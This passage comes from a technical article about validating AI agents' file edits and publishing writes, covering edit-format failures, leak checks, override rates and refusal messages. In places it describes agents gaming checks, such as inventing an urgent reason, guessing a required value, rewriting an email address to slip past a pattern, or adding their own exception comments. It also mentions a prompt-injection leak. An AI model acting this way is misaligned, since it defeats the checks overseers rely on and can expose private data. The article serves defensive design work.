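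The agent now corrects the total, but it rewrites the whole header to do so and changes the severity to `low`. The header still parses, matches the schema and has the right total. The validator can detect the severity change only by comparing the header with the previous draft, which shows two changed fields when the error message had identified only one to fix. This is the strictest check, and it needs the most information because the validator also needs the purpose of the change.

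### A valid file with half its records gone

The status page also reads a list of past outages:

```
{"outages": [
  {"date": "2026-07-14", "minutes": 18},
  {"date": "2026-08-02", "minutes": 7},
  {"date": "2026-09-21", "minutes": 95},
  {"date": "2026-10-05", "minutes": 42}
]}
```

Someone asks the agent to correct 95 to 59, and it writes this:

```
{"outages": [
  {"date": "2026-09-21", "minutes": 59},
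  {"date": "2026-10-05", "minutes": 42}
]}
```

The new file parses, and every record has a date and a whole number of minutes, as the schema requires. The validator could detect the loss by checking the number of records against a stored total of four, unless the agent had also updated the total. Comparing the number of records before and after the write is more reliable. Comparing the records themselves is better still, since the task allowed the agent to change only one of them.

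If an agent stops writing halfway through a file that needs closing brackets, the parser will detect that they are missing. In a format with one record per line, such as CSV, the parser won't detect the missing text if the file ends after a complete line.

### How much models damage documents

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured damage of this kind over many edits. The Microsoft researchers gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields of work, such as ledgers, recipes and subtitle files. They paired each editing task with its reverse. In one pair, the model splits a nonprofit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then, in a new session, merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would restore the original ledger, so the researchers could count any difference as damage. They ran ten pairs in a row, or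 20 edits, each starting from the result of the last.

One study used a separate parser for each field of work to compare what documents meant. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg did not lower a model's score, but changing it to 800 g lowered the score a lot. Comparisons that ignored the type of document did poorly, as did using GPT-5.4 as a judge. These results are a good reason to write invariants for each file format, despite the work.

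After 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was 50%. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models returned practically intact. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, preserved at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields.

About 80% of the total loss came from sudden critical failures, in which a single pair of edits caused a loss of at least 10 percentage points. GPT-5.4 had at least one such failure in 14% of runs after two edits and in 55% after twenty. A person who checks the first few edits and finds them perfect may therefore trust the agent too soon.

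To distinguish deletion from corruption, Laban and colleagues counted the elements of each document, such as ingredients or steps, before and after each pair of edits. They attributed a lower count to deletion and the rest of the damage to corruption. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest models mostly corrupted it. A validator that only counts elements would therefore miss much of the damage the strongest models do.

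IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows* quotes a practitioner who recommends word-count checks for documents that shouldn't change. An exact comparison is just as easy and also catches one word replaced by another. But it doesn't work for a task like splitting a ledger into several files, which moves nearly every line. For that task, the validator can count the entries and sum the amounts across all the new files, then compare both totals with the original.

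Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the experiment a stress test and points out that real systems can reduce the damage with "verification loops". Microsoft sells such systems, but the point seems fair, because nothing in the experiment checked one edit before the next began. Four of the models did about 6 percentage points worse when given tools to edit files and run code, though they used only a basic agent program. The models are also no longer current. OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, in versions only 16 months apart.

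Models can also change too much even when the result works. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) examined 530 repairs to nearly correct programs by five leading models. All the repairs passed their tests but changed far more text than necessary. A model might replace the way a function handled its data, add safety checks around it or change what it returned. Telling the models to preserve the original code helped. A validator can add a firm limit, such as a list of the functions an edit may change.

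### Where an edit lands

An agent that wants to change three lines usually doesn't send the whole file. It describes the change, and another program applies it. The agent can describe the location in several ways:

- **Line range:** "Replace lines 40 to 52 with this text."
- **Search-and-replace:** The agent quotes the old text and supplies the new text.
- **Unified diff:** The agent lists the removed and added lines with a few unchanged lines around them, as well as line numbers.
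- **Whole function:** The agent gives the function's name and a complete new version.

Suppose a colleague adds a line at the top of the file after the agent has read it. The text that was on lines 40 to 52 is now on lines 41 to 53, so an edit by line range overwrites the wrong text and reports success. A search for the old text would still find the right place.

Althoubi measured how often applying an edit goes wrong, using 640 edits to 224 real Python files. For each edit, Althoubi set the correct result in advance, wrote the edit in each format, and then shifted lines or changed the indentation in ways that might make the program applying it fail. Each of the 23,040 trials ended in a correct edit, an error message or a silent failure.

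| Edit format | Correct after shifts or reindentation | Silently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search-and-replace, exact match | 17.6% | 0% |
| Search-and-replace, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Search-and-replace, approximate match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff | 37.5% to 53.6% | 0% |
| Line range | 0% | 99.1% |

When lines had shifted by one, edits by line range never reached the right place and silently corrupted 99.1% of the files. Edits by function name went wrong in 12.7% of cases even when nothing had moved, because some files contain two functions with the same name.

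The zero rates of silent error for exact and spacing-tolerant search depend on how the program applying the edit handles repeated text. If the quoted text appeared in several places and the program took the first, about 2% of those edits were silently wrong. Approximate matching became much riskier when one edit changed several places in a file. Each place then had less text to identify it, and 39.3% of these edits were silently wrong.

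*Copy-as-Decode* (2026) tested edits derived from known correct results by applying them to unchanged files. Unified diffs, which include line numbers, always produced the right result, while search-and-replace succeeded in 81% to 94% of cases, depending on the collection. All 11 failures happened because the quoted text appeared more than once. These results seem to favour line numbers, which can help to choose between identical passages as long as the file hasn't changed. However, it is dangerous to rely on line numbers alone to identify the place to edit.

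Models also have trouble writing correct line numbers. In *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained the same small coding model on several formats. The model solved 14% to 38% of the tasks with diffs that a program applied by line number alone, 46% to 54% with diffs that identified the place to edit by its text, and 57% when it rewrote the entire code. Rewriting everything avoids having to locate the edit, but it takes longer and gives the model more chances to change something by accident.

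### Robust-Apply

Althoubi proposes an algorithm called Robust-Apply, which applies an edit only if it can identify the place with confidence. Suppose a file contains the headers of two outages, both with the severity `high`, and the agent wants to change the one from 5 October to `medium`. It quotes two lines as an anchor, the text that identifies the place:

```
date: 2026-10-05
severity: high
```

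Robust-Apply then works as follows:

1. It refuses the edit if the anchor is shorter than a minimum, which was 2 in the tests. If this means lines, `severity: high` alone would be too short.
2. It searches for an exact match, and then for a match that ignores differences in spacing. If it finds exactly one, it applies the edit there.
3. Otherwise, it scores how similar other passages are to the anchor, from 0 to 1, and takes the best two. It applies the edit at the best one only if that scores at least 0.90 and beats the other by at least 0.20.
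4. In all other cases, it leaves the file unchanged and returns an error to the agent.

Say a colleague has just corrected the date to 6 October, so the anchor no longer matches exactly. On a common measure of similarity, the right header scores about 0.97, and the other header, dated 21 September, scores about 0.87. The difference is only 0.10, so Robust-Apply refuses. The best match was the right one here, but the agent loses little by rereading the file. If the anchor had appeared twice word for word, both places would have scored 1, and Robust-Apply would also have refused.

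In 8,320 trials, Robust-Apply made one silent error. The standard program `patch` applied a unified diff at a shifted location because its settings allowed the surrounding lines to match only partly. Stricter settings would have prevented this error, but it shows that the 0% for diffs in the table is not an absolute guarantee. Many of the trials were also variations on the same edits, so they are weaker evidence than 8,320 independent trials would be.

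The safer method correctly applied only 51% of single edits to disturbed files, compared with 98% for approximate matching. It still seems worth using if the agent can reread the file and try again, and if nobody would otherwise notice a misplaced edit. If the program has thorough tests, approximate matching may be better, because the tests could catch many of its errors.

### An earlier check on edits

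Robust-Apply checks where an edit lands but doesn't check whether the resulting file parses. The coding agent in *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) edits by line range without checking where the edit lands, then runs a linter, a program that searches code for mistakes, on the result. If the edit has introduced a syntax error, SWE-agent discards it and shows the model the error along with the code before and after the edit.

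With GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, SWE-agent solved 18.0% of 300 real programming problems with this check and 15.0% without it. Chance may explain part of that nine-problem difference. In a larger set of 2,294 problems, 51.7% of the runs included at least one failed edit. The model had a 90.5% chance of eventually making a successful edit when it first tried, but only a 57.2% chance after one failed edit.

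*SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024) describes how researchers later extended the check to JavaScript. In either language, a linter accepts an edit that replaces the wrong lines if the result is still valid code. The check therefore works best with an edit format that identifies the lines to replace by their text.

### Checking a command before it runs

Agents also change files with shell commands, where there may be no proposed text to inspect. Althoubi's command checker checks only whether a command can run as written. In a test of 9,930 commands for 482 programs, it caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The valid commands came from tldr, a collection of examples written by people. The invalid ones had a program that didn't exist, broken syntax, or a made-up long or short option.

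The checks on syntax and program names alone caught half of the invalid commands and raised no false alarms. The lack of false alarms was partly guaranteed, because the test used the same shell functions as the checks to decide which commands were invalid.

The option check found 91.6% of made-up options. All its false alarms were real options that it had failed to extract from a program's help text. A refined version ignores options with one dash and several letters, such as `-name`, because their meaning is often ambiguous. This reduced the false-positive rate to 7.0% and left recall unchanged. However, none of the invalid commands contained a made-up option of this type, so the test couldn't show what the refined version might miss.

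The 91.6% mostly reflects the share of programs with help text that the checker can use, which was 91.1%, because the test and the checker both count an option as made up if it is absent from the help text. The result is weaker evidence of how well the checker would recognise a mistake that a model had actually made.

A command can pass all these checks and still destroy a file. For example, `sort outages.csv > outages.csv` is meant to sort a list of outages, but the shell empties the file before `sort` can read it. The command passes because its syntax is correct, the program exists and it uses no options.

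The errors in both of Althoubi's tests were artificial. The only real model output was 42 commands and 9 edits from a Claude model whose version Althoubi didn't record, and all of them were valid. The study shows which edit formats fail silently under given conditions, but not how often agents meet those conditions in ordinary work. It also used only one Linux computer and only Python files.

### Replacing the file in one step

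The `sort` command destroys the list because it opens the original for writing before the new version exists. Many programs have a milder form of this problem when they save a file. If such a program crashes halfway through, it leaves half a file behind, and the status page might read the list at exactly that moment. Checking the file afterwards would come too late. A safer order is:

1. Write the complete new version to a temporary file. It should be on the same disk as the original, but outside any folder that the shop publishes.
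2. Run all the checks on the temporary file. If one fails, delete the file and leave the original alone.
3. Check that the original hasn't changed since the agent read it. If it has, start again from the current version.
4. Rename the temporary file so that it takes the place of the original.

On Linux and macOS, renaming a temporary file to the original's name replaces the original in a single step, as long as both are on the same disk. Another program that opens the file gets either the whole old version or the whole new one. Copying the temporary file over the original doesn't guarantee this, because copying takes time and can stop partway.

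The temporary file must not change between the checks and the renaming. If a formatting program reformats it in between, the published file will differ from the one the validator approved. Another program could also change the original just after the comparison in step 3. If several agents share the file, they need a lock, which lets only one of them write at a time.

Renaming protects one file at a time. If the agent changes both the incident note and the list of outages, a reader might see the new note with the old list. Git can prevent this if the status page reads from the Git repository, because one commit can contain both files, and a push moves the shared branch to that commit in one step. Databases similarly hold back a group of changes until the program confirms them, and Althoubi suggests checking the changes at that point.

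### Constraining what the model can generate

All these checks examine text that the model has already written. Constrained generation, also called constrained decoding, prevents some errors while the model is writing. A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token it knows. A separate program tracks the format's grammar and excludes any token that would break it. After `"minutes":`, for example, it can allow digits and exclude letters, so the model can't write "about forty".

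The grammar may cover only the general format, such as JSON, or the shop's particular schema. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) compared both kinds of grammar on 100 examples. A grammar built from the schema gave better results than a general JSON grammar, which gave better results than no constraint.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks. Four of the models matched the schema in 78.6% to 92.9% of tasks without constrained decoding and in all tasks with it. The fifth matched it in all tasks either way. The content often improved as well. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text, and once they could write only numbers, they got all the receipt's values right.

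The constraint didn't help when a model had left out part of the task. One task required a web search and an email. The smallest model requested only the search, with or without the constraint, and its output matched the schema because the schema required only one or more requests. A stricter schema could have forced it to add a second request, but couldn't have ensured that the email made sense. Another model produced both requests under the constraint, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

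That email shows how checking differs from constraining. A check can refuse a write and report what is missing, so that the agent can look up when the outage ended and calculate the minutes. A constraint that requires the field forces the model to write a number even if it lacks the information to calculate one. The file then passes the schema check, which makes a wrong number harder to notice.

Constraints may also make the content worse. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier studies in which simple constraints led to valid but poorer answers and models reasoned less well when they had to answer in formats such as JSON. Chavan's models mostly became more accurate with constraints, but they were small and made many formatting errors without them. A team considering constraints should compare the values in the files as well as the share of files that match the schema.

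A team can use constrained generation only if it runs the model itself or the provider offers the feature. The constraint applies only to text the model generates under it, so it doesn't stop a shell command from damaging an existing file. The constraint also normally can't compare a new list with the old one to see whether records have disappeared.

The guarantee can fail even for the schema. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) distinguishes between schemas that a constraint program accepts without an error and schemas that it enforces exactly. A program might accept the shop's schema but fail to enforce a limit on the number of minutes. The model can also reach its maximum output length before it closes the last bracket. Running a parser and an ordinary schema check on the resulting file would catch both problems.

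## When should a check block, and what happens after it does?

Whether a check should block a write depends on how likely its alarm is to be real and how much harm would come from wrongly blocking or wrongly allowing the write. A parser that rejects a damaged header is rarely wrong, so a validator can safely refuse the write. Alarms about private data are much less reliable, and refusing a harmless note also does some harm.

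### Why rare leaks make most alarms false

Suppose the shop's agents make 10,000 writes, and 150 of them contain a leak. A check with 90% recall catches 135 of the leaks and misses 15. With a 5% false-positive rate, it also flags about 493 of the 9,850 harmless writes. These figures are illustrative, although the 1.5% leak rate is also the share of public commits in which GitGuardian found a secret.

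| | False-positive rate 5% | False-positive rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks caught | 135 | 135 |
| Leaks missed | 15 | 15 |
| False alarms | about 493 | about 49 |
| Precision | 21.5% | 73% |

A false-positive rate of 5% sounds low, but there are about 66 harmless writes for every leak, so nearly four out of five alarms are false. The general formula is:

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

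Here, r is the recall, f is the false-positive rate and b is the share of writes that contain a leak.

Raising recall so that the check caught all 150 leaks would increase precision only from 21.5% to 23%. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.5% would increase precision to 73%, but it would fall back to 21% if leaks were also ten times rarer. A team whose agents seldom leak anything therefore needs a very low false-positive rate, or most of its alarms will be false.

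### Weighing a leak against a wrong refusal

Even a check with many false alarms may be worth obeying if leaks are expensive enough. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, L the cost of a leak and W the cost of a wrong refusal. Letting the write through costs p × L on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × W. Blocking is cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × W, which gives this rule:

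Block if p > W / (L + W)

If a wrong refusal costs the shop €10 of somebody's time and a leak costs €100, the precision threshold for blocking is 10/110, or about 9%, so a check with 21.5% precision should block. In a private draft, where the same leak might cost €2 to clean up, the threshold is 10/12, or about 83%, so even the check with 73% precision should only warn.

The shop should apply the rule to each kind of alarm separately, because an average can hide a bad check. For example, the 628 alarms might include 120 from a search for token prefixes, of which 114 are real, and 508 from a search for nine-digit numbers, of which 21 are real. The overall precision is 21.5%, but it is 95% for the token search and only 4% for the number search. The shop should therefore block on token prefixes and warn about the numbers.

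The calculation also treats each refusal as independent, although people lose patience after many wrong ones. *For AI disclosure guards, the secret isn't the name. It's the approval* describes a guard that was switched off on its author's public websites, and says that people stop trusting a guard the first time it blocks their own published CV. A rule that is often wrong can therefore make the shop lose the protection of its good rules too.

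One drawback of refusing an agent's action is that it can leave work undone. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that checks every tool call against a formal policy. In simulated customer service, five Qwen models completed 72.7% of their tasks without the check and 68.9% when it refused forbidden calls and reported only that the call had not run.

In a separate security test, the agents' success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5% when they could read data but not write it. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely needed a write, success stayed at about 75%. An agent whose whole job is to publish notes would be affected most, since every wrong refusal holds up its main task.

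### Blocking on exact checks and warning on doubtful ones

Many validators block when a reliable check finds something and warn when a less reliable one does. GitHub's push protection began with 69 patterns for tokens it could detect accurately. GitHub had also changed the format of its own tokens to make them easier to recognise, and worked with other providers on theirs. This reduces false alarms, but a team can't change the format of names or home addresses.

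The sample policy for escoffier-labs' Content Guard blocks secrets and details of internal networks, but only warns about personal data. It can also call a model to look for personal data, and its developers recommend treating the model's findings as a reason for review until a team has shown that they are reliable enough to justify blocking.

Reliability alone is a poor basis for choosing the tier, because it doesn't measure how much harm publishing the data would do. A validator can identify 10.20.30.40 as a private address with certainty, yet publishing it may do little damage. A trained recogniser might assign only a 60% probability that a sentence contains a customer's diagnosis, but the cost rule would still favour blocking it. The stricter escoffier-labs policy for public repositories blocks personal data.

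A warning also needs somebody to act on it. If the shop's agent works overnight and the warning goes to a log, Lena Hartwig's email address will be public before anyone reads the log. When an agent runs unattended, the validator should hold writes in the doubtful tier until a person has looked at them, or at least return them to the agent once for another look.

GitHub's Safe Outputs, the system with a separate publishing job, shows how a warning can come too late. When its threat detection runs in "warn" mode and finds a problem, GitHub's specification divides the operations into three groups:

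- The job still creates issues and comments, but adds a prominent caution and a label.
- It turns a direct change to a pull request's branch into a new pull request, so that somebody can review the change.
- It refuses operations such as merging a pull request or closing an issue.

Publishing a write with a caution attached works well for a bad code change, which a reviewer can reject. For a leak in a public repository, the caution would appear on a page that already shows the private data. A validator for private data should therefore refuse or hold any public issue that it flags.

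### Redacting instead of blocking

Redaction avoids the delay of blocking a write. If the validator replaces Lena Hartwig's address with the team mailbox, the note can go out immediately and the agent doesn't have to try again.

However, a redaction can break a file that was valid before. Suppose the note's header has a field for a contact, and the validator replaces the address with a placeholder:

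```
contact: [redacted]
```

In YAML, square brackets mark a list, so the field now contains a one-item list instead of text. The header still parses, but it no longer matches a schema that requires text, and the status page may fail to display it. The validator should therefore redact before checking the structure.

Redaction can also change the meaning. A rule for nine-digit numbers might turn "the log grew to 512345678 bytes" into "the log grew to [redacted] bytes", which removes the explanation for the full disk. A wrong redaction can go unnoticed, since the write succeeds and the agent may never learn that the text has changed. Under the cost rule, it may still look less serious than a wrong refusal because nobody has to wait. Under GitHub's specification, text cleaning is "lossy" and the original is not kept, to prevent attempts to get around the cleaning. The shop would be safer keeping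 the original privately and telling the agent what the validator replaced.

escoffier-labs treats prose and files differently. Its publishing check writes a cleaned copy of a pull request's description and by default only reports what it found there. If it finds something that its policy blocks in the files or the commit messages, it stops. This makes sense, because a reader can cope with a placeholder in a sentence, while a program may not cope with one in its settings. But the protection depends on publishing the cleaned copy. If the agent posts its original draft instead, the report won't stop it.

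When a check finds a credential in code, blocking the write is usually better than replacing the credential. Replacing a password with a placeholder prevents the leak but leaves a program that can't log in. The agent has to make the code fetch the password from somewhere outside it, and it will only do that if it is told about the problem.

### Exceptions and overrides

Any validator that blocks will need exceptions, such as the test card number in the incident note. With Content Guard, a writer can put an "allow" comment on the same line or the line above. Reviewers can then see the exception next to the text it covers, but the exception stays in force if somebody later changes that text. The agent can also write these comments, and if the validator accepts them, the agent can bypass the check. The validator should therefore accept only exceptions that a person has approved.

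An allowlist kept outside the agent's reach avoids this problem, but its entries go out of date. Lena Hartwig's address may be on the list because she is the press contact. If she moves to another department, the validator will keep allowing her address until somebody removes it from the list.

Content Guard lets a team attach a note to each entry explaining why it is there. In the essay on disclosure guards, each approval also has a date and covers one kind of fact about a company or person. For example, an approval to name an employer doesn't cover a story about what happened inside the company. The author marks some entries "ask-every-time" so that nobody relies on an old approval for a new case. An expiry date would also help, because somebody would then have to confirm that Lena Hartwig is still the press contact.

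#### How often people override a check

Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues (2022), in *Why secret detection tools are not enough*, measured overrides at a large software company, which they don't name. The company's scanner blocked any push that seemed to contain a secret, but developers could bypass it by adding a special string to the commit message or to a file. This is what they did about roughly 142,000 warnings between June 2019 and May 2020:

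| Developer's response | Share of warnings |
|---|---|
| Removed the suspected secret | 26.2% |
| Left out the file or abandoned the work | 22.4% |
| Bypassed the warning once | 44.2% |
| Suppressed the warning permanently | 7.2% |

Developers overrode 51.4% of the warnings. They did so more often for files containing keys (about 58%) than for documents (about 45%).

Many of these overrides were reasonable. Rahman and colleagues surveyed developers who had recently bypassed the scanner, and 50 of the 113 who replied said the text wasn't a credential. But 41 said it was. Of these, 16 had already removed it, 9 intended to, and 16 had decided to leave it in, some because the credential was only for testing. If the survey was typical of all the overrides, developers overrode a correct warning in about 19% of cases. The estimate is rough because only a quarter of those invited replied, and they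 were judging their own decisions.

Developers cited false alarms, deadlines and the difficulty of removing a secret from a project's history as reasons for overriding the scanner. Those who removed a secret needed 6.6 pushes on average, compared with 2.6 for those who bypassed the warning once, although a few extreme cases raised these averages. A validator that makes problems easier to fix may therefore reduce overrides even if its precision stays the same.

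Of the developers who had received a warning, 20% made 85% of the overrides. Rahman and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including time pressure and projects that trigger many false alarms, but didn't test them. A team that sees the same pattern should check for projects with many false alarms before blaming the developers.

At this company, a second system kept tracking secrets after an override, and the researchers recommend this kind of check to others. It works better inside a company than on the public internet, where it may come too late.

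On GitHub, a developer may bypass push protection because the secret is for testing or the alarm is false. GitHub's *Push protection is generally available and free for all public repositories* (2023) adds the example of a developer who must fix an outage quickly and deals with the secret afterwards. A person may reasonably make that choice, but an agent shouldn't make it alone. Organisations can instead require somebody else to review each request, and GitHub's *Metrics for push protection bypass requests* (2024) describes how they can see the number of requests and the average review time. A team can use these figures to check whether its reviewers are keeping up.

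### What a refusal should contain

An agent that receives a puzzling error may have only the error message to go on, whereas a person could ask a colleague. The message therefore largely determines what the agent tries next.

In Safe Outputs, the gateway that receives the agent's requests checks limits while the agent can still correct a request without a new run. GitHub also requires each tool's description to state the limits, so the agent can follow them from the start.

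If the agent exceeds a limit, the error message must name the limit, give the actual value and explain how to fix the problem. In GitHub's example, the message states that a comment has 15 mentions and the maximum is 10, and advises the agent to mention only essential participants.

The specification also shows how easily such messages go wrong. In GitHub's example, the code E007 means that a comment has too many mentions, but in the list of standard errors it means that a request to GitHub has failed. A program that relies on the code alone might resend the same comment, as if the service had been briefly unavailable. The limit of 65,536 characters for a comment is also awkward because it includes a footer that the system adds later, so the agent has to leave room for text it can't see.

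A leak check should follow GitHub's rules, except that it shouldn't repeat the private value. An error that quotes a password copies it into the agent's session, and perhaps into a log that other people read. Microsoft's *Examine GitHub Push Protection* shows a refusal that gives the type of secret, the file, the line and a shortened form of the key. Those details are enough to find the key. The refusal also explains how to bypass the block, which is useful to a developer but better left out of a message to an agent.

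For the incident note, the refusal might look like this:

```
Blocked: incident-note.md, line 9
Rule: no staff email addresses in public notes
Found: 1 address (allowed: 0)
Fix: use support@example.com instead
```

*VibeGuard* (2026), which checks software packages before publication, gives every finding a remedy that can be understood on its own, because the developer may not know the technical terms. The message should also make clear whether repair is possible. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) uses one message for an action that the agent should revise and another for a task that it should give up. If someone asks the shop's agent to publish the customer list, rewording won't make the write acceptable, and a hint to "remove the email addresses" would only lead to more attempts.

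### How agents respond to a refusal

Sankar and colleagues compared bare refusals with refusals that named the broken rule and added a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange. Each of the five models attempted 278 customer-service tasks under each condition:

| | Bare refusal | Rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Refused calls, including repeats | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions refused | 620 | 526 |
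| Actions that later succeeded after the agent met the requirement | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The hints clearly reduced pointless repetition. The increase in successful repairs was also statistically significant, but the increase in completed tasks could be due to chance. Still, with hints, the completion rate was no longer significantly below the 72.7% the models reached without a check.

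Many of the refused actions had no acceptable version, which partly explains the low recovery rate of 9.1%. If an airline's policy forbids cancelling a ticket, for example, the agent should give up. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, which is small compared with the leading models. The policies also covered refunds and bookings rather than leaks, and an agent may find it easier to replace an email address than to obtain a customer's approval.

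In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) found the same repetition when a guard blocked calls without naming an acceptable next step. Their own guard suggests either a step that must come first or corrected values for the call.

A program can sometimes work out the repair itself. Sankar and colleagues replayed the refused calls and searched for small changes that would satisfy the policy. They found one for 88 of the 252 calls refused because of a wrong value, typically in two milliseconds. Most of the changes sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received these suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have helped.

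The search guarantees that the policy allows the new call, but only the author of the rules can define which changes preserve the user's intention. Putting quotation marks around the note's title is safe because the text stays the same. Changing a severity of `urgent`, which the schema doesn't allow, to `high` may not be what the writer meant. The validator could make the first change automatically but should only suggest the second.

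### Changes that only satisfy the check

An agent can also respond to a refusal by making the error disappear without fixing the problem. In a travel-booking task studied by Anand and colleagues, the rules allowed business class only for urgent trips. Agents often invented an urgent reason and then tried to book a business-class ticket.

An agent correcting the incident note could also pass the check without fixing the problem. If the schema requires an end time, the agent may guess one instead of looking it up in the monitoring log, and the guess will satisfy the schema even if it is wrong. If the validator blocks Lena Hartwig's email address, the agent may replace the @ with "at" so that readers can still contact her, which avoids the validator's pattern but still makes the address public.

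The validator can catch some of these changes by comparing the new draft with the refused one. It can search for the private value in other forms and check that the agent changed only what the error required. It should also take its evidence from a source other than the agent. Anand's guard allows business class only if the session record shows an urgent reason, and Sankar's reads the customer's approval from a separate record. Similarly, the shop could check the times in the note against its monitoring log.

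After a failure, an agent may also reach the same goal by another route that lacks the original protection, as *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) warns.

### Repeated attempts and approvals

Some designs refuse a doubtful write once, then accept it if the agent submits it again, treating the second attempt as acknowledgment of the warning. This lets work continue without human review, but it assumes that the agent considered the warning before resubmitting.

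The results from Sankar and colleagues make that assumption doubtful. After bare refusals, one of the smaller models made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions, or about 1.9 attempts per action. With hints, it still made about 1.4 attempts per action. If the second attempt had counted as an acknowledgement, many forbidden calls would have gone through just because the agent retried them.

When *AgentVisor* (2026) refuses a call, it explains the rule and the limits, allows the agent one revised attempt, and runs the revised call immediately. The paper reports that one correction is enough in most cases. A validator that checks for leaks should inspect the revised text as strictly as the original, because the agent may have removed one address and left another.

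A validator can let a repeated write through if a mistake would do little harm, as with a link to 127.0.0.1 in an incident note. Somebody other than the agent should approve writes that contain personal data or credentials.

Sankar and colleagues describe a stricter form of approval. It works only once, for one exact action, with the same values and database state that the user saw. For the shop, an approval would cover one version of the incident note and one destination. If the agent then changed a sentence, it would need a new approval.

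That protects against reusing an old approval, but not against recording one that nobody gave. In the experiments, another model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes produced incorrect approvals. A real system should record a click by a person who has seen the text.

A claim that somebody has given permission is also weak evidence. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), all the agents stopped at a notice denying them access to a server when nothing else authorised them to continue. But when they were told in their instructions that the owner had approved the work, the most capable of them went ahead. The test used older models, including GPT-4o. Going ahead wasn't necessarily wrong, since an owner may really have approved. But a validator shouldn't depend on how an agent chooses between an access notice and a claim of approval.

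### When to call a person

An agent shouldn't retry a refused call forever. *OSGuard* (2026) gives it a fixed number of attempts after a refusal. *GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also blocks the call permanently after the last attempt and alerts a person. The alert includes the full history and every earlier error message, so the person doesn't have to reconstruct what happened.

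In tests, checks for invalid values, skipped steps and unnecessary calls rescued 19.9% of the runs that had otherwise failed, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, whose agent platform was part of the benchmark, and the checks didn't look for private data. Still, the result suggests that some kinds of check can achieve the lower false-positive rate in the first table.

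For the shop, waiting until the last attempt would sometimes be too late. The validator should call a person immediately in these cases:

- The decision depends on a fact that the validator doesn't have, such as whether Lena Hartwig is the press contact.
- The agent asks for an exception to a rule that blocks.
- The validator finds a working credential that may already have reached a place where others can read it, because somebody may have to replace it.
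- The task itself seems to require publishing private data.

People can review only a limited number of alarms. At two minutes each, the 628 alarms in the first example would take about 21 hours, and the 184 from the more precise check would take about six. Reviewers who get too many false alarms may start approving flagged writes without reading them, much as developers learn to bypass a scanner. The shop should therefore send reviewers only the cases the agent can't repair.

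While the agent waits, it must not report the note as published. Safe Outputs has a `report_incomplete` signal for tasks that fail because a tool or service is unavailable. GitHub's system then treats the run as failed, even if the agent program ends normally, and by default opens a tracking issue. A validator could use a similar signal for refused writes. The explanation in that signal is also a write, and the tracking issue is public if the repository is, so the explanation has to pass the same checks as the note.

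## Which leaks does a text check miss by nature, and what else catches them?

A reviewer who sees only flagged notes misses any leak that the check doesn't flag. Better patterns would catch some of these leaks, but others contain nothing that a pattern could match. A note may be private only because of where its text came from or who will read it. It may also contain private data in an image, reword a private fact, or add a detail that seems harmless alone but identifies somebody when readers combine it with earlier notes.

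### Text that is private because of its source or audience

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains how the same words can be harmless in one place and a leak in another. In her account, privacy depends on whether a flow of information fits the norms of its setting about who may tell what to whom, and on what terms. Patients expect a doctor to send their test results to a specialist, for example, but not to their employer.

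Suppose the line "Questions to lena.hartwig@example.com" appears in two of the agent's writes, a support ticket to the shop's hosting company and the public incident note. The theory describes each flow by the same five features:

| | Support ticket | Public incident note |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Lena Hartwig | Lena Hartwig |
| Type of information | Work email address | Work email address |
| Sender | The shop | The shop |
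| Recipient | Engineers who are repairing the server | Anyone |
| Terms | For use during the repair | None |

Lena Hartwig's email address belongs in the ticket, because the engineers need to reach somebody and an employee who handles outages would expect them to have it. It doesn't belong in the public note unless she is the press contact. A pattern for email addresses treats both writes the same, since it detects only the type of information. A rule that also checks the audience can distinguish them, but it can't check what she has agreed to, because that isn't in the text.

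The theory doesn't supply the norms, so someone at the shop has to write them down, and people can reasonably disagree about them. The theory is also easy to misapply. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of research on agents and privacy, cites a warning that work on language models often departs from the theory it claims to use.

The source of a text matters as much as its audience. "The old checkout closes in March" may come from a press release or from an unannounced plan, and the words are the same either way. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* describes the GitLost attack of July 2026, in which text from a private repository reached a public comment. The attack didn't depend on the text looking like a credential.

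### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control addresses this problem by tracking where data came from and restricting where it may go. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* recommends it because a model can mistakenly take any action a user could request, so relying on the model to behave well isn't enough.

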